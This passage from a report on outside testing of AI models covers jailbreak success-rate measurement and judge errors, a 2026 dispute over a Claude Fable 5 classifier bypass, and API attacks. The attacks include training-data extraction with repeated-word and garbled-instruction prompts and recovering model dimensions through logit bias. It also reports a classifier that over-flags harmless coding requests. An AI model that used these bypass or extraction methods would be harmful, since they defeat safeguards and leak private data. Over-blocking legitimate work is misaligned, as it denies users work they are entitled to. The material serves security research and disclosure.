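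Franco's results are easy to reconcile with FAR.AI's because the two studies counted different things. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, meaning no single reusable method that works on most requests in an area. Franco found 620 confirmed jailbreaks across all the attacks, but he counted individual requests that an attacker model got through with wording made for each. He also tested a much broader range of harms, including insults and copyright infringement. On cybersecurity requests, tree search succeeded against Fable 5 only four times. The results for Opus 4.8 are more worrying. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any area, yet Franco's tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests.

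### One try or many

Franco defines the attack success rate as confirmed jailbreaks divided by attempts. Other studies use the same term for the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in many tries, which can be far higher. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared one method given 392 tries per request with another given a single try. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

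They also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries each, had reported an 88% success rate for the best method on the same model. The judges weren't identical, but repetition may explain most of that method's success.

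Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has data for calculating jailbreak success rates both per message and per person. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. Jailbreaks succeeded in 2.8% of the messages, and 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons benchmark, 1.4% of single attempts to jailbreak GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would succeed about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests will fail no matter how often they are repeated.

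The success rate also depends on the choice of requests. Some of the 160 requests in the Llama test were not harmful by any reasonable standard, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering a request like that raises the success rate without revealing a weakness in the model. FAR.AI's expert reviewers reduced this risk, although they agreed less about the requests on chemistry and explosives.

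### How the judges change the results

When a test produces hundreds of thousands of answers, another AI model usually judges whether each one is harmful. The choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. *JailMeter* (2026) compared several automated judges on 330 answers, of which people had labelled 73, or 22%, as successful jailbreaks. A judge called JailbreakRadar caught 98.63% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 29.09% of the answers it flagged were successful. It must have flagged about 248 answers, which would turn a true success rate of 22% into a reported 75%. StrongReject, the judging method that shares its name with the benchmark in GPT-5's system card, caught only 25.71% of the successful jailbreaks.

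Yet Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that StrongReject agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the same answers, which would be impossible if it had missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Mu applied the published scoring rules using a recent Qwen model. The most likely explanation is that the other study applied them using a different model, which would mean that two papers can name the same judge and measure different things.

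False alarms matter most when a model is hard to jailbreak. The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly counted as successes between 3.9% and 5.8% of the answers that people had labelled as failures. If it were the only judge, the measured success rate for a model that nobody could jailbreak might be higher than the 2.72% that Franco found for Fable 5. This is a good reason to require agreement among several judges, as Franco did.

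Even then, the result depends on how many judges must agree. Franco's strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, and his most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust of the three Claude models under every voting rule he tried. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but better when he required three or more.

The panel also reviewed only the answers that a single model flagged during the attacks, so it couldn't recover any jailbreaks that model missed. For tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used a different flagging model than in the other campaigns. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the answers that model flagged, compared with 59.9% for tree search on Fable 5. The different model may have been stricter and discarded more real jailbreaks, in which case Fable 5.1's measured rate is too low.

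FAR.AI's judges made mostly the opposite error from JailbreakRadar. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated system had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = (share of real jailbreaks caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

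For a jailbreak that works every time, the second term is zero and the measured rate is 76.4%, barely above FAR.AI's 75% threshold. In biology the system missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so a perfect one would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. That weakens the evidence that all four models are well defended in biology but doesn't eliminate it, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The errors must therefore be uneven, and the system may mostly miss borderline answers. FAR.AI could check this by having people read the biology answers from the combinations that came closest to passing.

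## When a jailbreak is serious: the Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Success rates measure how often jailbreaks work, but not how much damage one could do. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a single jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its classifiers passed requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

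According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic's system card had already disclosed that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which can only be true if UK AISI's jailbreak worked on a limited range of requests.

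Within about a day of the launch, an anonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny's evidence included screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, public information. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, but Anthropic said a true jailbreak must also get past the separate classifiers and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Pliny is known for breaking new models quickly and Anthropic was selling Fable 5 partly on the strength of its safeguards.

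Amazon's researchers also found a way around the safeguards, and they told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday, 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. This version comes from people familiar with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may prefer to look like a reluctant informant. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate, reporting that Amazon called officials to share an urgent report and that at least five other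 companies called as well.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic said the company had no notice before a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. David Sacks, who advises the administration on technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026).

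Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

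Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion.

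Moussouris describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gathered open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and wrote new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes worked.

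Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. This code may be one of Moussouris's test scripts, described differently. Programmers often check a patch by running the attack it should stop, and the same script would succeed against any computer without the patch.

Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. It wrote only that the technique had identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic had already reviewed the report that it believed had prompted the order.

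### Attack or routine defence?

Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. In calls with Anthropic, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and they reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

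The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this had any connection to the order. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. The order's scope fits that explanation better than the jailbreak, because a flaw in Fable 5's classifiers is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners already allowed to use its hacking abilities. Officials were probably worried about who could use the underlying model, and the Amazon report gave them an occasion to act.

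Moussouris thinks Amazon's researchers were doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of security experts joined her in an open letter against the controls, though she acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that AI models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits since the previous year. These experts use such models in their jobs, so they lose out when a good one disappears. Moussouris had spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement that accidentally covered defensive work, so she already had firm views on export controls when she read the report. On the other hand, she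 was publicly criticising a decision by the Commerce Department, and she sits on one of its advisory committees.

Anthropic argued in its defence that less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done. When it gave them the same task, several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it names in connection with the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong financial interest in this result, because it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. But others can easily repeat the test if they have the report, and the signatories of the open letter also said that other models could reproduce the findings.

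The comparison is seriously limited, though, because it shows only that weaker models could match what Amazon got from Fable 5 on Amazon's code. The vulnerabilities in that code were either already public or planted by the researchers, and Anthropic called the ones it reviewed relatively simple. The comparison therefore can't show how the models perform on harder vulnerabilities.

The more important question is whether "fix this code" would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model can find. Moussouris's argument gives some reason to think it would. If a model can't repair code without finding what is wrong with it, a classifier that blocks requests for flaws but allows requests for repairs leaves much of the dangerous ability available. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but neither its posts nor Moussouris's describe a test on harder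 code. Such a test would have done more to settle the dispute than showing that another weak model could do the easy task.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this summary after the two sides had settled, when both wanted the matter closed. If the summary is accurate, it is still fairly good evidence, because CAISI was contradicting the impression its own department had given. The finding concerns the general quality of the safeguards and leaves open the narrower question about harder code.

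### Safety margins, narrow jailbreaks and universal ones

Anthropic's case also depends on which requests its classifiers block. Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless ones, such as debugging, to clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Requests between these extremes could come from either a defender or an attacker. A classifier set to block only harmful requests would miss some of them, so Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

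A jailbreak can therefore defeat the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it gets an answer that the company blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help, which limits what an attacker can do with it. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Unlike FAR.AI, Anthropic doesn't give a numerical threshold for "universal".

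On 30 June Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5, including Amazon's, as minor. That is debatable under Anthropic's own list of what the classifiers should block, published a few days later. Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as a low-risk use, a category that largely overlaps with the safety margin. But it listed exploit development as a high-risk use and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained falls well within the safety margin. The exploit demonstration looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak, though a weak one, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

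This finding belongs under "disputed" in the five classes used earlier. Anthropic had warned customers that narrow jailbreaks would exist, but it isn't public whether its testers had tried this route before launch.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

Along with that list, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each is several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level. The table applies the published rules to the Amazon finding.

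| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | 0, because weaker public models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Low, but above 0: several vulnerabilities, mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Low to middling: a plain request, then several manual steps |
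| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | 0 while the report was confidential; the maximum once the prompt was public |

A score of 0 for capability gain ends the process, so the finding is rated CJS-0. By comparison, Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

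The zero would not hold if the same technique gave attackers even a slight advantage on harder code. Capability gain would then rise to at least 1, and the other three scores would count. Discoverability would now be at its maximum, because the dispute made the prompt famous. Even before that, the prompt was easy to discover, because programmers type the same request every day.

Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors can raise it, for example when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch, but they can't lower it. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the Amazon report, which, if true, would have been a reason to raise the level. Anthropic's new classifier, which it trained in about two weeks, weakens that argument, but only for the technique in the report.

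Capability gain also depends on when it is scored. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something very valuable, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. This is reasonable, but it means that when one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models become less severe on the CJS scale, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable.

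### What the scale leaves out

The main criteria leave out what a jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CNAS proposes four rival criteria, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. The CJS scale has no equivalent, although depth could matter a lot for hacking, where an attack may require many steps.

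The scale's four scores also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak, although Anthropic considers active attacks when deciding how quickly to respond. Organisations have rated software flaws for about two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's proposal. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS because the scores ignore whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them. Resilient Cyber's writer favours moving work on the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation with its own broader AI scoring system, but is a founding member of that OWASP project and acknowledges the bias.

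Letting developers grade jailbreaks of their own models may be a bigger problem than any missing criterion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but warn that developers have an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity. They want an outside organisation to do the grading, with similar standards for biological, chemical and other dangers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would gain influence from such a system. The Amazon case still supports their point, because the score of zero for capability gain rests mainly on tests by Anthropic, whose product was off the market.

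The proposal had not become a settled industry standard by December 2026. In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft and asked for comments. Anthropic itself had continued to refer to the scale, linking to it in the system card for the newer Mythos 5.1.

### What the dispute changed

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't apply to jailbreaks in general, and rewording the request might lower it. Blocked requests go instead to Opus 4.8, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests, so someone who repeated Amazon's test might get much the same help as before. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique could also have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 can find. If Anthropic is right that it exposed none, the classifier added very little security.

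Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier now flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment. While Resilient Cyber's writer was preparing the article on jailbreak scoring, a request for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the classifier and fell back to Opus 4.8.

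The precedent set by the export control order may matter more than the classifier. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but its influence didn't depend on winning in court. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so a discovery by outside testers after release led to more government testing before future releases.

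Anthropic had objected that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every frontier release, because every model has them. FAR.AI's results a month later support this objection. It found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which on breadth alone are much worse than what Amazon reported. The government's best reply is that a narrow jailbreak matters more when the model is more dangerous. This is sensible, but officials would need to show that the jailbreak gives access to the dangerous abilities, and they have not published evidence that this one did.

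CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for such cases. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations on it and test it against other companies' models before the government decided how to respond. Much of this can be done quickly, as Anthropic had checked the reported capability against GPT-5.5 and other public models by the night of the order.

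## Extracting data, copying parameters and misusing fine-tuning through the API

Besides looking for jailbreaks, academic researchers have used customer access to recover text from a model's training data, work out some of its weights, and test how a little fine-tuning changes its behaviour. Much of the best-known work dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact attacks matter less now than the methods and what researchers learned about testing.

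### How researchers recognise memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, but a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

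People outside the company can't look up a closed model's training data, so they mostly use the length of a match with existing text to judge whether output was memorized. The usual standard is a match of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments), or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this threshold in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after checking news articles that were newer than their reference text. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no passage longer than 25 tokens with the reference text, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

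A long match proves nothing if the prompt contained the answer. A chatbot will repeat the first line of a novel on request whether or not it has seen the novel before. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by running the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries that postdate its training. They score each passage by how readily the model produces it, then calculate:

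p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

If a suspect passage scores higher than all 99 unseen comparison passages, the p-value is 1/100. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is that low will wrongly label an unseen passage as memorised at most 1% of the time, provided the comparison passages are similar to the suspect one.

The comparison with unseen text matters most for short matches. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8% of the passages it had never seen. Around a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text.

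The same method can identify memorised text that would almost never appear in an answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, a book passage could count as memorised even when the model's chance of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. Finding such passages requires exact probabilities, which closed APIs rarely provide, so outside testers will tend to underestimate how much a closed model has memorised.

### ChatGPT and the repeated word

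In July 2023, while working on a different paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt repeated the word "poem". He and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, turned this into an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of the ChatGPT model that OpenAI sold through its API. They asked the model to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the web.

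To check for copying, the researchers combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for 50-token matches with the model's outputs. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included parts of novels, whole poems, computer code and an exact bitcoin address. Of the outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

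These numbers are lower limits, because the researchers' nine-terabyte dataset covered only part of what OpenAI might have used. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their dataset. They also estimated that a bigger budget would recover about a gigabyte, but this figure is quite uncertain because it assumes that ChatGPT would behave like a smaller open model. They rejected capture–recapture, the method described earlier for estimating how many problems testers have missed, because some passages come up far more often than others.

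The most important result for pre-release testing is that the standard methods would not have detected the memorised text, because chat training had hidden it without removing it. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched the web text, which made it look more private than any other model in the study. Nasr and colleagues then gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorised, and it completed 3.5% of them. A related model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%.

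The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days, as is customary in computer security, and published on 28 November. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* that ChatGPT afterwards began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a possible violation of its terms. The researchers' summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, warns that blocking the prompt stops one exploit but doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability: the model has memorised its training data and can be made to stop behaving like a chatbot.

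OpenAI probably missed this leak. It knew that models memorise text, because its GPT-4 report described training the model not to reveal training data. But it has not published any evidence that it knew about this route or the scale of the leak. None of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users seems to have recognised it either. Several people posted about the strange repetitions in August 2023 without realising that the text was training data. OpenAI had a great advantage over these users because it could have tested the model as it was before chat training.

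Of the production models the team tried, the repeated-word attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) added a second attack that used fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. Together the two attacks recovered thousands of training passages from commercial models. Later researchers have mostly tried to extract whole books, where they know in advance what to look for.

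### Recovering whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the continuation came close, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text, until the model refused, reached the end or used up the budget.

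Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. They then compared the output with the book, joined matching stretches separated by small gaps, and discarded any stretch shorter than 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Garbled instructions needed | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim stretch | Cost of the continuation requests |
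|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, for example, but its refusals were inconsistent, and restarting from the first sentence of a later chapter could produce other text. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, including two in copyright in the United States, *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

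As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and extraction failed at the first step with all four. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because extraction also failed with all four on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that has been in a well-known collection of pirated books for years. The length of the matches is much more convincing, since no model would write thousands of words of *Harry Potter* by chance.

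The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, possibly just because it had newer models. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

The companies already knew that their models could reproduce books. Google had a filter that returned an empty answer when it detected copyrighted text, though the researchers found a way around it. The companies may not have known that someone could recover three-quarters of a bestseller for $2.44 without a jailbreak. How much they knew matters in court, because developers have told regulators that their models don't store copies of their training data.

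OpenAI has also argued that the New York Times, which is suing it, misrepresents how readily ChatGPT repeats articles. The Times's complaint listed 100 examples. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) describes extracting some of those articles by manipulating the model's context in three ways. This doesn't really contradict OpenAI, because a model can have memorised an article and still hardly ever repeat it to ordinary users.

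### A disputed result about novels

Fine-tuning gives outsiders another way to extract memorised books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages in an author's style. They used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services for the two closed models. Then they gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and collected 100 attempts at each passage.

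Fine-tuning models only on novels by Haruki Murakami led them to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Some verbatim passages were longer than 460 words, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper disputes that figure. The measure behind it counts a word as recovered if it falls in any run of five words that matches the book, in any attempt. Five words such as "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries also supplied the characters, the events and their order, so any good writer might reproduce some of the original wording. Cooper has some stake in the argument, having co-written both of Nasr's papers and the one by Ahmed and colleagues, which all use stricter measures. But anyone can check these objections against the data.

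One version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes the breakdown by length that Cooper wrote was missing, and the figures support both sides. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, the average score was 48.5%. Of the words counted as recovered, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Those long runs would cover less than 3% of an average book, but they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's versions and 43.6% in its versions of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Fine-tuning did bring out large parts of a few popular books, but the typical score consisted mostly of matches too short to prove anything.

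Liu and colleagues also compared the books with unrelated books and with text that the models wrote for those, and found few chance matches. This rules out common phrases as the main explanation, but not leakage from the summaries, because the models wrote the text for each unrelated book from a different summary. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training, which would settle the question fairly well.

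The method is impractical as a way to avoid paying for a novel. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, and a user would need the original book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. The results are more useful as evidence that chat training hides memorised text, especially alongside a test on the open model Llama-3.1-405B. The version without chat training reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Chat training suppressed most of this, and fine-tuning on Murakami recovered much of it.

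### Reading a model's size from its scores

Developers also keep the design of their models secret. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no details of the model's size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that customers could calculate part of a model's design from the log-probabilities that some APIs returned.

Just before a model picks its next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, g. It multiplies g by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a raw score for every token:

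z = W · g

The length of g is the hidden dimension, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192, so the 32,000 scores a model produces can't all vary independently.

A toy model has five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. A customer sends it three prompts and sees only the last three columns of the table.

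| Token | Row of W (secret) | Scores after prompt 1, where g = (1, 2) | Scores after prompt 2, where g = (3, 1) | Scores after prompt 3, where g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

For every token, the third column's score is twice the first plus the second. The third prompt therefore gave no new information about W, and further prompts wouldn't either. Because g has two numbers, all possible score columns lie in a two-dimensional plane within a five-dimensional space.

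With thousands of tokens, nobody could spot this by eye, so Carlini and colleagues calculate singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each independent direction. In this example they are 21.9, 2.7 and 0. The customer counts the nonzero values and learns that the hidden dimension is 2. In a real model, rounding errors leave tiny values instead of exact zeros, so the researchers look for the sharpest drop. They tested the method on six open models whose dimensions they already knew, and for five of them the result was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

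Commercial APIs made this harder by returning log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But OpenAI and Google offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's score. Suppose the toy API shows only the top two tokens. After prompt 1 these are D and C, and E is hidden. If the customer adds 10 to E's score, it rises to 9 and E appears at the top, 5 above D. Subtracting the 10 shows that E was originally 5 below D. Repeating this for all tokens gives their scores relative to D, which is enough for the calculation.

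The attack also recovers W itself from the same data, up to a linear transformation that no customer can determine. For example, doubling the first number in every row of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models. Two older ones, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding these cost $1 and $2, and recovering W cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the dimension cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering W would cost about ten times as much, but they didn't extract it. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

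This work was not unaffiliated by the definition used earlier, because OpenAI gave permission in advance, employed one of the researchers and had a say in what was published. However, the method needed only a customer's access, and Finlayson and colleagues (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and proposed defences, including banning requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues, however, saw no need for companies to change their APIs, because customers could use the leak to hold them to account. In the toy model, every score column lies in the same plane. If the company changes W, the plane tilts, which a customer can detect. If the scores for the same prompt change but stay in the plane, something earlier in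 the model has changed. The plane also identifies which model is answering.

After the disclosure, OpenAI and Google sided with Carlini and changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper describes these changes only as similar to its own proposals. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the words of their own prompts. Such restrictions also deprive other researchers of useful data.

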